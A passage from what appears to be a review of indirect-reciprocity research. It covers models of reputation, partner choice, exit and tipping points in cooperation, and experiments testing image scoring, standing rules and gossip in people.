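With partner choice, image scoring did as well as the standing rule, so observers no longer needed to know whom a donor had refused. Cooperation was still 96% when each player was donor and recipient only about once per generation, so direct reciprocity was not responsible for it. In groups of four, players often had nobody suitable to choose, and defectors occasionally invaded.

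When choosing was itself a trait that could evolve (last row of the table), about half the players chose their recipients and half accepted random ones, roughly what chance would produce if neither had an advantage. Among players who always help, choosers and non-choosers bear the same cost and earn the same reputation, so selection does little to favour choosers. If choosers become rare by chance, defectors can return, as they did when unconditional cooperators replaced discriminators.

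Roberts also made choice costly by giving donors a chance of losing their turn each time they rejected someone. Cooperation and choosiness fell, but he found both remarkably robust. In his model, however, every donor receives 1 for playing, which offsets the cost of helping, so a cooperator that loses its turn earns the same as one that helps. Deducting a search cost from choosers' payoffs would be a harder test, because players who skipped the search would then earn more.

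### Leaving the game

In some situations, people cannot pick a better partner but can walk away. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Reputation-Based Voluntary Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2026) let players pay to inspect their partner before deciding. Inspection reveals the partner's current strategy perfectly, so reputation here does not depend on past behavior.

Besides unconditional cooperators and defectors, there are two types of exiter, which inspect every partner and leave if it is an unconditional defector or a defective exiter. Cooperative exiters cooperate with all other partners, and defective exiters exploit them. A player who leaves receives a fixed exit payoff, and its partner gets nothing. The table gives the payoffs to the player on the left when exploiting a cooperator yields 1.5, each inspection subtracts 0.4 and the exit payoff is 0.6.

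| | Cooperator | Defector | Cooperative exiter | Defective exiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Defector** | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Cooperative exiter** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Defective exiter** | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

When nearly everyone defects, defectors earn 0 and exiters earn 0.2, so exiters spread. If the payoff for leaving were only 0.2, exiters would earn −0.2 and defection would be stable. In large populations with random meetings, cooperation therefore survives only if the payoff for leaving exceeds the cost of inspecting.

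For the payoffs in the table, the population settles at about 22% cooperators and 11% cooperative exiters. Defectors and defective exiters make up the remaining 67%, in proportions that depend on the starting point, and all four types earn a payoff of one third.

Leaving a defector does not lower a player's reputation, which again avoids the problem with justified refusals. But the exit payoff is another assumed source of income. If it represents what a person earns by working alone, some people might leave without inspecting anyone, and they would earn 0.6 in every encounter, almost twice as much as the four types in the model. Shen and colleagues omit this strategy, although earlier models of voluntary participation centred on it. Their result therefore depends on allowing only players who have paid for an inspection to leave.

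Networks allow cooperation under less favourable conditions. Shen and colleagues simulated 40,000 players with four neighbours each. On a square grid with the same temptation and inspection cost, defectors took over when the payoff for leaving was 0.1. At 0.4, which only just covered the inspection cost, three strategies kept replacing each other locally: defectors invaded cooperators, cooperative exiters invaded defectors, and cooperators, who avoided the inspection cost, invaded cooperative exiters. At 0.5, defective exiters joined the cycle. At 0.9, defective exiters eliminated the unconditional defectors, and the remaining three strategies continued to replace each other.

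Small-world networks gave similar results. On random networks with four neighbours per player, which have the shortest paths between players, high exit payoffs instead led to lasting oscillations in which all four strategies survived. When players in a large population met at random, the share of each strategy stopped changing.

### When reputation decides the game

Reputable players may get better terms with their existing partners instead of choosing new ones. In the model by Yue and colleagues, players whose reputation is above the population average count as high-reputation, and all others count as low-reputation. Two high-reputation players play a high-value game, and two low-reputation players play a low-value game. A mixed pair plays the high-value game with probability $p$. Players then update their reputations, and one player compares its fitness with a neighbour's. Fitness is a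 weighted sum of payoff and reputation.

A cooperator gives up 1. In the main runs of the low-value game, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.1, and defecting against a cooperator gives 1.1. Payoffs in the high-value game depend on the players' reputations, which range from 0 to 2. If both players have reputation $r$, mutual cooperation gives each of them $r - 1$, and defecting against a cooperator gives $r/2$. The gain from defecting is $1 - r/2$, compared with 1 in the low-value game. It is 0.2 when both players have reputation 1.6 and zero when both have the maximum reputation of 2.

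Good reputations thus make cooperation more productive and defection less tempting. For example, reputable firms may get larger contracts and spend less guarding against each other. But a player who cooperates with a defector still loses 1 in both games.

Because the dividing line is the average reputation, nobody would be above it if everyone reached the maximum of 2, and the whole population would play the low-value game. A single persistent defector would lower the average slightly and restore the high-value game for everyone else.

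On a square grid with $p = 0.9$, cooperators became dominant even when defecting against a cooperator in the low-value game gave a payoff of 2. Cooperation was concentrated among players with high reputations. The starting distribution of reputations had little effect on the final outcome. However, average reputation fell as the weight on reputation in fitness decreased, which suggests that the better game alone does not always support cooperation.

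Yue and colleagues report that cooperation dropped sharply when this weight fell to about 0.6 on the grid and 0.75 on a small-world network. They attribute the difference to the small-world network's short paths, which let changes spread quickly. But players had four neighbours on the grid and an average of ten on the small-world network. More neighbours mean larger total payoffs, while reputation is still limited to 2.

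In the subsidy calculation, a weight of 0.6 lets the largest possible reputation lead offset a payoff lead of 3, or 0.75 per neighbour on the grid. Offsetting the same lead per neighbour with ten neighbours would require a weight of about 0.79. This is close to the reported weight of 0.75, so the number of neighbours could explain most of the difference even if short paths have no effect.

Zhang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because players have four neighbours on average in both of their networks. In their main version, though, the game two neighbours play depends on their actions rather than their reputations. The game has a higher benefit if both cooperated in the previous round and a lower benefit otherwise. Reputation affects only fitness and copying.

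The change of game alone can make defection less profitable than cooperation. With benefits of 6 and 3 and a cost of 1, a lone defector among cooperators on a grid eventually earns 3 from each of its four neighbours, or 12 in total. Each neighbour earns 5 from each of its three other partners and loses 1 to the defector, for a total of 14. If the benefit stayed at 6, the defector would earn 24.

Both networks reached full cooperation when the two benefits differed by more than 1.6. For smaller differences, cooperation depended more on the level of the lower benefit on the small-world network than on the grid, where raising it from 3 to 5 made almost no difference. The small-world network was also more sensitive to how much weight reputation had in copying. A larger number of neighbours therefore does not fully explain its greater sensitivity.

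## When small changes switch a population between cooperation and defection

In some network models, cooperation collapsed after a small reduction in the weight given to reputation. Positive feedback can cause such abrupt changes. If more players help others of good reputation, a good reputation is worth more, so still more players gain by helping. The same process works in reverse when fewer players help.

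### One outcome or two

A response curve shows when such a loop has more than one outcome. Suppose that players either discriminate or defect, that the game is long and that everyone knows every reputation. A good reputation is then worth $bz$, where $z$ is the share of discriminators. Suppose also that the cost of helping differs between players and averages 1. The share of players who would gain by discriminating, because their own cost is below $bz$, is

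$$f(z) = \frac{1}{1+\exp[-(bz-1)/s]},$$

where $s$ measures how much costs vary. At $s = 0.25$, about three quarters of players have costs between 0.5 and 1.5.

For $b = 3$, if 20% of players discriminate, only 17% gain by doing so, and the share falls. If 30% discriminate, 40% gain, and the share rises. The share stays constant where $f(z) = z$, at 2%, 23.5% and almost 100%. The middle point is unstable because the curve's slope there is above 1, so one more discriminator gives more than one other player a reason to discriminate. At the two outer points the curve is nearly flat, so small disturbances die out. If all costs were equal, the curve would be a step at one third, the threshold share of discriminators found earlier.

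| Benefit $b$ | Discriminators if costs are similar ($s = 0.25$) | Discriminators if costs vary widely ($s = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 2% or 100% | 96% |
| 2 | 2% or 98% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 27% |

The left-hand population is bistable for any benefit between about 1.7 and 5.3, and it shows hysteresis. If the benefit falls slowly from 6, nearly everyone discriminates until the benefit drops below 1.7, and then cooperation collapses. Raising the benefit back to 3 does not restore cooperation, because the few remaining discriminators still earn too little. Cooperation recovers only when the benefit exceeds 5.3. In the right-hand population, the share of discriminators rises and falls smoothly with the benefit. Two outcomes are possible only if $s$ is below 0.5, so a self-amplifying loop does not by itself make a population bistable.

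### When players choose how much to give

Variation between players has a different effect when players choose how much to contribute. In *Reputation can enhance or suppress cooperation through positive feedback*, McNamara and Doodson (2015) study games in which players contribute to a common good, differ in the cost of contributing, and can adjust their contribution according to their partner's reputation. They find that reputation destabilises the selfish equilibrium, at which each player contributes only as much as directly benefits itself.

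The variation in costs helps explain why. Players with low costs contribute more, so a partner's reputation indicates how much it will give, and players do better by responding to it. If everyone contributed the same amount, reputations would carry no information and players could ignore them. Once others respond to reputation, a player's contribution also affects what it will receive from later partners, so the selfish amount is no longer the best one.

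Whether players then give more or less depends on how they respond to each other's contributions. In an invented example, a player who contributes $u$ when its partner contributes $v$ gets a payoff of $u + v + kuv - u^2$. The player maximizes its own payoff by contributing $(1+kv)/2$, which rises with the partner's contribution if $k$ is positive and falls if $k$ is negative. The table compares typical players who cannot influence their partners with players whose partners know their usual contribution and respond selfishly to it.

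| | Contribution without reputation | Contribution with reputation | Payoff without reputation | Payoff with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 0.5$ | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.11 | 1.41 |
| $k = -0.5$ | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

McNamara and Doodson find that reputation raises cooperation if a player's best selfish contribution increases with the partner's, and lowers it further if the best contribution decreases. In the first case, a reputation for generosity makes partners give more, as when two hunters succeed only if both make an effort. In the second, a reputation for laziness makes partners give more. For example, if someone is known never to clean a shared kitchen, others may clean it.

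The donation game falls between the two cases. A selfish player does best by giving nothing, whatever the partner gives, and so has no reason to respond to reputation. Discriminators respond to reputation by definition, and the models need a separate explanation for why their strategy persists.

### A small chance of knowing who punishes

Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001), in *Reward and Punishment in Minigames*, found that even a very small reputation effect can create a second stable outcome. In their game, two players decide at the same time whether to send each other a gift. In their numerical example, giving lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. Each player can then punish a partner who sent nothing, which lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the partner's by 2. A strategy specifies whether to give and whether to punish, so there are four strategies.

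Without reputation, cooperation eventually fails. When everyone gives, nobody has to punish, so punishers and non-punishers earn the same payoff and their shares drift. Defectors can invade once fewer than half of the givers punish. Even failed invasions reduce the share of punishers relative to non-punishers, because punishing defectors lowers punishers' payoffs. In Nowak and Sigmund's two-round model of discriminators, by contrast, a failed invasion left cooperation better protected.

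If givers have a 10% chance of discovering that their partner never punishes, and send nothing when they do, non-punishers lose a gift worth 3 in one encounter out of ten, so punishers earn 0.3 more. Selection now keeps punishers common among givers, and a population of giving punishers becomes stable. Universal defection is also stable, so the outcome depends on where the population starts.

In an infinitely large population, this switch occurs however small the chance of discovery is. But at 0.1%, punishers lead by only 0.003, and drift could easily outweigh that in a small population. A stable outcome may also be hard to reach. If only giving punishers and non-punishing defectors are present and the reputation effect is negligible, punishers must make up two thirds of the population to win. If defectors also have a 10% chance of recognising punishers and giving to them, both effects together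 lower this share to 56%. With a fine of 5 and a negligible reputation effect, one third is enough. Sigmund and colleagues find that random disturbances eventually lead to cooperation when givers always know who does not punish.

Reputation helps the group by making players more willing to exploit those who will not punish, a result that Hauert (2007) calls intriguing in *Reward & Punishment*. It also benefits punishers individually, because their reputation brings them gifts that non-punishers do not receive.

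Rewards produce less stability than punishment. In a second game, recipients can return part of a gift instead of punishing defectors. Without reputation, giving again disappears. If defectors have a small chance of learning that a partner rewards gifts, and give when they learn this, the population can move through four stages. First, willingness to reward spreads because it attracts occasional gifts. Then giving spreads because rewards make it profitable, recipients stop rewarding, and finally donors stop giving. The population can stay near one stage for a long time before suddenly moving to the next, and random disturbances make the sequence of events unpredictable. Sigmund and colleagues conclude that reputation is essential in both games but works much better with punishment.

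### Learning agents on a grid

Spatial clusters can strengthen the feedback between reputation and strategy locally. In *Reputation assimilation mechanism for sustaining cooperation* (2025), groups of reputable cooperators on a network expand, merge and eventually dominate the population. *Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process that succeeds in some runs and fails in others under the same conditions.

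Their 10,000 agents play with four neighbours each on a square grid. Mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0. Defecting against a cooperator pays $1+t$, and cooperating with a defector pays $-t$, so defecting always brings an agent $t$ more. Reputation is a bounded score between 0 and 1 with step $d$. (Zhao and colleagues write $b$ for the temptation $t$ and $c$ for the step $d$, although neither is a benefit or cost of helping.)

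These agents also use Q-learning, but they keep separate estimates for each possible number of cooperators among themselves and their neighbours. The reward they learn from is

$$F = (1-\bar R)\,\pi + \bar R\,\bar\pi,$$

where $\bar R$ is the neighbours' average reputation, $\pi$ the agent's own average payoff per game and $\bar\pi$ the average of its neighbours' payoffs. An agent among disreputable neighbours cares only about itself, and an agent among neighbours with perfect reputations cares only about them.

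This weighting itself favours cooperation. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by $t$ but raises each neighbour's by $(1+t)/4$, since the neighbour gains $1+t$ in one of its four games. Cooperation therefore gives the higher immediate reward if

$$\bar R > \frac{4t}{1+5t}.$$

At $t = 0.47$, the neighbours' average reputation has to exceed 0.56. Zhao and colleagues stress that reputation in their model leaves the game's payoffs unchanged and gives no direct incentive to cooperate. But it changes the reward that guides learning, making agents altruistic towards reputable neighbours. As with the fitness bonus in other network models, nothing explains why agents should have this concern for others, since an agent that considered only its own payoff would earn more.

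In the simulations, populations reached full cooperation for temptations $t$ up to 0.42, whatever the reputation step $d$. Above that, the outcome changed abruptly. At $t = 0.47$ and $d = 0.5$, some runs ended with almost no cooperation and others with about 80%, although they differed only in their random starting conditions. At higher temptations, all runs ended in defection.

An approximate theory in the same paper helps to explain these results. It begins with equations for the average reputations of cooperators and defectors:

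$$\frac{dR_C}{dt'} = d\,(1-R_C), \qquad \frac{dR_D}{dt'} = -d\,R_D.$$

Here $t'$ is time. Cooperators' reputations approach 1 and defectors' approach 0, and the step affects only how quickly this happens. The equations don't account for agents keeping their old reputations when they switch strategies. In the simulations, agents who kept switching had reputations around 0.5.

With reputations at 1 and 0, the theory gives an agent's chance of cooperating for each number of cooperating neighbours:

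| Cooperating neighbours | Temptation 0.3 | Temptation 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 3% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 58% | 25% |
| 3 | 98% | 98% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Here too, a small change in temptation has a large effect. If cooperators were scattered at random, cooperation would spread from any starting share above 43% at a temptation of 0.3, but only from shares above 68% at 0.45. The simulations start with half the agents cooperating, which is above the first threshold but below the second.

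On the grid, cooperation can recover even in the second case, because cooperators form clusters. A defector at the edge of a cluster may have three cooperating neighbours even when few agents cooperate overall. Near the critical temptation, cooperation first fell almost to zero. In some runs, it then recovered from the surviving clusters after about 100,000 steps. In the others, the clusters disappeared, and agents then seldom had cooperative neighbours, so they hardly revised their initial random estimates of how to act among them.

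Zhao and colleagues test for hysteresis by following the solution of their approximate equations first as temptation rises and then as it falls. The two curves differ over a range of temptations, so the population's past affects its current level of cooperation. As temptation rises, cooperation collapses at a temptation of about 0.45, close to the transition in the simulations. In the simulations, they compared only runs with different random starts, which is evidence of bistability but not a direct test of hysteresis. A direct test would raise and then lower the temptation within one run, while agents kept their reputations and what they had learned.

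Cooperation also required agents to learn slowly and weight future rewards heavily. Fast learners overwrote their earlier experience and settled on defection before reputations could build up.

### When reputations lag behind

Most models in this field avoid these questions of speed by separating the time scales. Besides frequent interaction, another justification, from Morsky and colleagues, is that players cannot judge how well a strategy does until it has had its full effect on their reputation. That argument is weaker for people who copy a successful neighbour after a few encounters.

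When reputations change slowly, a different strategy can win. Suppose that discriminators and defectors are equally common, everyone starts with a good reputation, and observers all use Simple Standing. For $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, defectors at first have a payoff higher by 1, because they receive as much help as discriminators and give none. With settled reputations, discriminators win if their share exceeds one third, which is well below their initial share of one half.

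How often observers update reputations can determine whether discriminators recover from a decline, even when the payoffs and the rule stay the same. Time is measured here in units over which a constant payoff lead of 1 would multiply the ratio of one strategy to the other by about 2.7. If observers update each reputation once per unit on average, the replicator equation predicts that discriminators fall to 39% of the population and then recover. If they update it once every two units, discriminators fall below one third after about 1.1 units and never recover.

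Delays can also turn a stable mixture of strategies into a cycle, because strategies keep responding to conditions that no longer exist. *Hopf Bifurcations in Replicator Dynamics with Distributed Delays* (2017) proves this for two strategies. Once the average delay passes a critical value, the strategies' shares oscillate permanently, and the oscillations grow gradually as the delay increases. *Evolutionary dynamics of the delayed replicator-mutator equation* (2021) also finds lasting cycles in the prisoner's dilemma, but with biological delays these require a high mutation rate. Neither result concerns reputation, but they suggest that stable mixtures of cooperators and discriminators might oscillate if reputations are slow to settle.

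### When cooperation changes the environment

A third variable can also stabilise the loop. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a shared resource, such as a fish stock, whose state $n$ ranges from 0 (scarce) to 1 (abundant). Cooperating reduces a player's payoff by $nc$ and defecting reduces it by $(1-n)c$, a difference of $(2n-1)c$. When $n = 1$, this is the ordinary donation game. When $n$ is below one half, cooperating reduces the payoff less than defecting does.

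The resource changes according to

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \eta\,n(1-n)\,[\theta f - (1-f)],$$

where $f$ is the rate of cooperation, $\eta$ the speed of environmental change and $\theta$ the strength of recovery. The resource recovers if $f$ exceeds $1/(1+\theta)$, which is 25% for $\theta = 3$.

In a fixed environment, discriminators can displace defectors only when their share of the population exceeds a threshold. For $b = 3$, $c = 1$ and error rates of 2%, the threshold is 35% at $n = 1$ and 18% at $n = 0.75$, and it disappears at $n = 0.5$. A population of defectors therefore cannot last when its behaviour changes the environment. Defectors deplete the resource until cooperating is advantageous, discriminators spread, and the resource recovers. By then, discriminators can be common enough to resist defectors even in an abundant environment.

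With all three basic strategies present and $b = \theta = 3$, Jiang and colleagues find that discriminators take over from every starting point under Stern Judging. The same population is bistable if the environment is permanently poor or permanently rich. Changing the speed $\eta$ affects how long the process takes but not where it ends. Under Shunning, however, weak recovery leads to lasting oscillations between cooperators and discriminators.

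They report that under image scoring, defectors still take over from some starting points after long fluctuations. This is hard to reconcile with their equations, in which a population of defectors exhausts the resource and unconditional cooperators then earn more than defectors. The simulated populations may have stayed near full defection for a very long time without being stable there.

The main result depends on the assumption that scarcity makes cooperating individually profitable. In a real fishery, each crew may still profit by taking the last fish. If the extra cost of cooperating fell only to 0.3 in the poorest environment, discriminators would still need a share of about 11% to spread, and universal defection would remain stable. *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026), which leaves out reputation, finds that two outcomes can persist despite the feedback. Jiang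 and colleagues still assume that reputations settle quickly, so their model does not show what happens when reputations and the environment change at similar speeds.

### Tipping points in reputation alone

In all these cases, strategies or learned habits change along with reputations. In the three-player games of Wei and colleagues, where reputations are either good or bad, the level of good reputation can settle at either of two values even if no one changes strategy. In two-player games, it usually settles at only one.

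The difference comes from how hard it is to recover a good reputation. Under the strictest rule studied, a bad player in a three-player game can become good only by cooperating when both other players are good. If a fraction $h$ of the population is good, the chance of meeting two such players is $h^2$. In a two-player game, a bad player needs to meet only one good player, and the chance of that is $h$.

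Suppose observers wrongly give a bad mark 5% of the time and a good mark 0.01% of the time, good players otherwise stay good, and 2% of the population is good. In each round, about 0.1% of the population loses a good reputation. In the two-player game, about 1.9% regains one, so reputations recover. In the three-player game, only about 0.05% regains one, so reputations decline further. The three-player population settles at about 94% good if it starts above a tipping point near 5%, and at about 0.2% good if it starts below it.

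This population also shows hysteresis. The upper level disappears if the failure rate of intended cooperation rises above about 54%. Almost everyone then has a bad reputation, and even eliminating the failures would not bring good reputations back.

Mistaken good marks can prevent this trap by giving bad players another way to recover. In the example that Wei and colleagues examine most closely, reputations have a single stable level as long as mistaken bad marks are at most about 20 times as common as mistaken good ones. Rules that let bad players redeem themselves when few others are good also avoid a second stable level.

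## Experiments with people

In the models, donors look at a recipient's record, observers judge actions by some rule, and players gain more from a good reputation than they give up to earn it. Experimenters have tested these assumptions separately, mostly with students playing for small sums of money.

### Helping those who have helped

Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, turned Nowak and Sigmund's simulation into an experiment with eight groups of ten Swiss students (one group had nine). The students played six rounds under pseudonyms, acting as both donor and recipient in each. A donor could give up 2 Swiss francs so that the recipient got 4. Before deciding, the donor saw every "yes" and "no" the recipient had chosen as donor. The students knew that recipients could not repay them directly.

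In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had higher average scores than those who got nothing. If scores made no difference, a result at least this one-sided would occur about 3.5% of the time. Students who rarely gave money gave it mostly to recipients with very high scores.

*Cooperation through Image Scoring* (2020) reports a close replication with 60 people in London, again in groups of ten. The donor gave up £0.50 and the recipient got £2. Roles changed at random over twelve rounds, and donors saw only how often the recipient had given in his or her last five turns as donor. On a scale from −5 to +5, recipients who got help scored on average 0.92 above the mean for their group and round, while those who didn't scored 0.46 below it. The effect is large by the usual standards of psychology, but uncertain with so few people ($p = 0.015$). The London participants who seldom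 gave were no more selective than the others. The paper also lists nine earlier experiments with the same basic design, all of which support the main result. Five of them share authors with the original study.

The analysis left out eight people who always helped and three who never did. A second analysis that included them found no significant effect. These eleven look like the unconditional cooperators and defectors of the models, but six decisions per person are too few to be sure. Participants helped about 70% of the time. If everyone had helped at random at that rate, eight or nine of the 60 would have helped every time, but probably nobody would have refused every time. The three who never helped were therefore probably real defectors, while the eight who always helped may not have had a fixed strategy.

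In London, people who gave more often earned less (a correlation of −0.52), partly because anyone the computer often chose as donor had fewer chances to receive. People's final scores had no significant relation to their earnings. The paper attributes this to the short game, and its estimates support that explanation. They imply that helping instead of refusing raised a donor's chance of getting help by very roughly six percentage points each time they were later a recipient. In a long game, a player is a recipient about five times before a decision drops off their record, so the extra help would be worth about 61p, against a cost of 50p. In a twelve-round game, a player is a recipient fewer than three times after the average decision, so the extra help would be worth about 34p. The six-point estimate is imprecise, and the value in a long game could easily be below 50p too.

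### Excusing justified refusals

Image scoring and the standing rule are both compatible with refusing to help people with bad records, but they differ over how others should then treat the person who refused. In *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001) designed an experiment with 23 groups of seven to distinguish the two rules. One member of each group had secret instructions to refuse help every time. Refusing to help this player counts against a donor under image scoring but not under the standing rule.

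Over 16 rounds, people who had refused to help the planted defector were themselves refused help almost as often as image scoring predicted, and much more often than the standing rule predicted. They seemed to expect this, because they compensated by being more generous to everyone else, which would be pointless if they thought others would excuse them for refusing the defector.

In 12 of the groups, donors also saw how the recipient's own earlier recipients had behaved (second-order information). Donors in the other 11 groups saw only the recipient's decisions. The second-order information made no obvious difference.

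Later experiments found people more willing to excuse a refusal to help someone selfish. In *Reputation-based cooperation* (Swakman, Molleman and colleagues, 2016), participants generally helped people who had refused to help selfish players, and withheld help from people who had refused to help helpful ones. Many based their decisions on first-order information alone, but a substantial fraction consistently considered second-order information too.

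In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, Tateishi and Imada (2026) review other experiments with mixed results. In one by Bolton and colleagues, cooperation was highest when donors received both first-order and second-order information. In another by Ule and colleagues, donors could buy second-order information for a small fee. Among donors who helped conditionally, about twice as many relied on first-order information alone as used both.

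A minority of this size would often be too small to protect discriminators. Suppose everyone discriminates and a third of them excuse a refusal to help a defector. A player who refuses a defector then loses the help of the other two thirds. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the player saves 1 but can expect to lose 2. Refusing is worthwhile only if the benefit is less than 1.5 times the cost. Half of all donors would have to excuse the refusal at the benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 in the Swiss experiment, and three quarters would have to at the ratio of 4 in London.

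### How people rate a refusal

Scenario studies ask people to rate donors without playing the game themselves, which gives a more detailed picture of their rules. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, showed each participant one of 18 scenarios. The donor either helped or refused, and both donor and recipient had a good reputation, a bad one or none. Participants treated people without a reputation as neutral. Their typical ratings of the donor after the encounter were as follows:

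| | Donor was bad | Donor was neutral | Donor was good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helps anyone** | Neutral | Good | Good |
| **Refuses a good or neutral recipient** | Bad | Bad | Neutral |
| **Refuses a bad recipient** | Bad | Neutral | Good |

In the participants' ratings, helping raises a player's reputation one step and refusing lowers it one step, but refusing a bad recipient leaves it unchanged. This amounts to a bounded score with an exception for justified refusals. Yamamoto and colleagues describe it as an extension of L1, one of the leading eight rules, to more than two levels. L1 also did well in theoretical work when observers disagreed. The participants' ratings share one of L1's strengths, which is that defectors cannot gain a good reputation by refusing each other.

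Tateishi and Imada asked 604 people in Japan to rate 16 donors each on a scale from 0 to 100. Each donor had either helped or refused a recipient who, in their own last five turns as donor, had given every time (a good recipient) or never (a bad one). Participants rated donors who refused a good recipient about 16 points lower than donors who refused a bad one. They rated donors who helped a good recipient only about 4 points higher than donors who helped a bad one, so the recipient's reputation affected ratings more when the donor refused.

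The study also tested whether people save effort by considering second-order information mainly within their own group. The experimenters grouped participants by whether they chose paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. When donors helped, the recipient's reputation made 6 points more difference if both players belonged to the participant's group than if neither did. When donors refused, group membership made no clear difference, although justified refusals matter most to the theory.

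Participants' answers about whether they would give money to each donor contradict their ratings. The odds of a yes were about three times higher for donors who had refused a good recipient than for donors who had refused a bad one. Tateishi and Imada suggest that people may dislike extreme altruists, such as a recipient who gave five times out of five. But participants also preferred donors who had helped such a recipient, which this explanation would not predict. Some participants may have answered about the recipient instead of the donor. Both the ratings and the answers to this hypothetical question are weak evidence about behaviour.

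### Memory and missing information

Milinski and colleagues suggested that the standing rule might require too much working memory. Their participants had to follow six other people over 16 rounds while making their own decisions. In a scenario study, participants see the recipient's reputation next to the donor's action and have nothing else to remember. This could explain why people use second-order information more in scenarios. But the studies differ in many other ways, and Tateishi and Imada recommend an experiment that varies mental load directly.

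People can also reduce the load by checking the recipient's reputation only when someone refuses to help. Several of the studies in Tateishi and Imada's review found this. If people help 70% of the time, as they did in London, observers need to check the recipient's reputation for only three actions in ten.

Milinski later added that missing information affects a running score much less than it affects judgments of refusals, which can require knowledge of several earlier actions. An observer who sees 80% of all actions will have seen any given three only 51% of the time. But if someone has helped 17 times and refused 3 times, for a score of 14, the same observer would still put the score at about 11.

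Gaps in information cannot directly explain the 2001 result, because those participants had watched every interaction. Milinski argues that people prefer image scoring because standing strategies failed too often in the past, when information was incomplete. That is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. A public label that sums up each person's reputation would remove both difficulties, and the scenario studies in effect supply one. The evidence most likely means that people can excuse justified refusals, and often do, but much less reliably when they have to work out the history themselves.

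### Reputations without partner choice

When people respond to reputations, cooperation rises only if they also change their own behaviour to earn good ones. The students in Semmann's experiment did so when later donors could see their contributions. In *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation*, Samu, Számadó and Takács (2020) tested a harder case, in which people learned about most others through gossip.

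In their experiment, 160 people in Budapest played in groups of 20 with randomly changing partners. Two players each earned 1,500 forints if both cooperated and 500 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2,500 and the cooperator earned nothing. After five rounds, the experimenters introduced reputations. From then on, participants in each round saw the choices in one game between two other people, could send a happy, neutral or sad face about up to four people, and privately scored everyone else from 0 to 100.

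The experiment had four versions. Participants could either give everyone a high score or had to divide a limited number of points, and a person's average score either affected their earnings or did not. Cooperation changed as follows:

| Reputation points | Effect on earnings | Rounds 1–5, without reputations | Round 6, with reputations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | None | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| Unlimited | Paid | 29.1% | 33.8% |
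| Limited | None | 21.6% | 28.4% |
| Limited | Paid | 21.1% | 32.9% |

Only the increase in the last row was statistically significant. By the end, cooperation in all four versions had fallen back to its starting level or below.

Participants' behavior matched the early steps of the loop. Gossip mostly matched what people had seen, scores rose after cooperation and fell after defection, and participants cooperated more with people they had scored highly. But the opponent's reputation had little effect on how they judged an action, so this experiment offers little support for second-order rules. Its participants, like those in 2001, had to remember what others had done, and they knew each other only by number.

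The reward for cooperating was small. People who cooperated scored a partner about 28 points higher for cooperating than for defecting. Earnings depended on the average score from 19 people, so these points raised the partner's average by 1.5, which was worth about 30 forints a round. Cooperating meant giving up 500 or 1,000 forints, and the higher score would have brought in only about 500 even if it had lasted through all 17 remaining rounds. Cooperators could also have gained from better treatment by future partners, but people could not see the scores that others had given, so a good reputation spread slowly.

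### Choosing partners by reputation

When people can choose their partners, a good reputation can also attract more partners. *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games* (Tsvetkova, 2021) compares experiments in which participants could drop partners and find new ones with experiments that paired them at random.

In an experiment by Cuesta and colleagues (2015), 243 people played a prisoner's dilemma in networks of 17 to 25. They began in a ring with four partners each and could change partners over 25 rounds. Depending on the version, they saw none of the others' past actions, or the last one, three or five. Showing these records raised cooperation, and participants were more willing to cooperate with people who had good records. They excluded defectors only when they could see records, and the networks stayed much denser when they could not.

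The design made records unusually important. Without them, participants did not know what each partner had done in the previous round, so they could not tell whom to drop. They also had little reason to drop anyone, because cooperating with a defector paid zero, the same as mutual defection.

In another experiment, by Melamed and colleagues, participants learned what their partners had just done even in the version without reputations. Partner choice alone produced almost universal cooperation, over 95% in the main versions, and reputations did not make cooperators cluster more. Gallo and Yan (2015) found that cooperators formed clusters only when participants could see both the records and the structure of the network. People can identify a good partner from a record, but they presumably also need to see who is connected to whom before they can move towards a group of cooperators.

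Records also add little when the same two people keep meeting, which already allows direct reciprocity. In *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016) had 156 people play repeated two-person prisoner's dilemmas in groups of six. Some saw only the outcomes of their own games, while others saw every game in the group. The extra information did not promote cooperation.

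These results suggest that a public record matters most when people learn little about their partners from their own experience. They also support the idea behind the partner-choice models, that cooperators can protect themselves by leaving defectors.

Fixed networks have increased cooperation much less in experiments than in models. Takács and colleagues suggest several reasons, including benefits that are too low. In simple models without reputation, a network can sustain cooperation if the ratio of the benefit of helping to its cost, $b/c$, exceeds the number of partners each player has. People may also respond to how many of their neighbours cooperate, regardless of what those neighbours earn. In the models, clusters of cooperators grow because players copy successful neighbours, so these clusters may never form if people pay little attention to others' earnings.

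### Who earns more

Tsvetkova used data from nine experiments to find out how reputations affect inequality. She measured the spread of final earnings and, separately, how closely earnings matched people's rates of cooperation. If reputations lead everyone to abandon defectors, for example, earnings may become more unequal but match cooperation more closely.

When experimenters paired people at random, records reduced the spread of earnings in seven of eight comparisons. When people chose their partners, records increased it in ten of 23 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Only the experiment by Cuesta and colleagues showed a significant increase. Reputations therefore do not seem to make groups more unequal in general.

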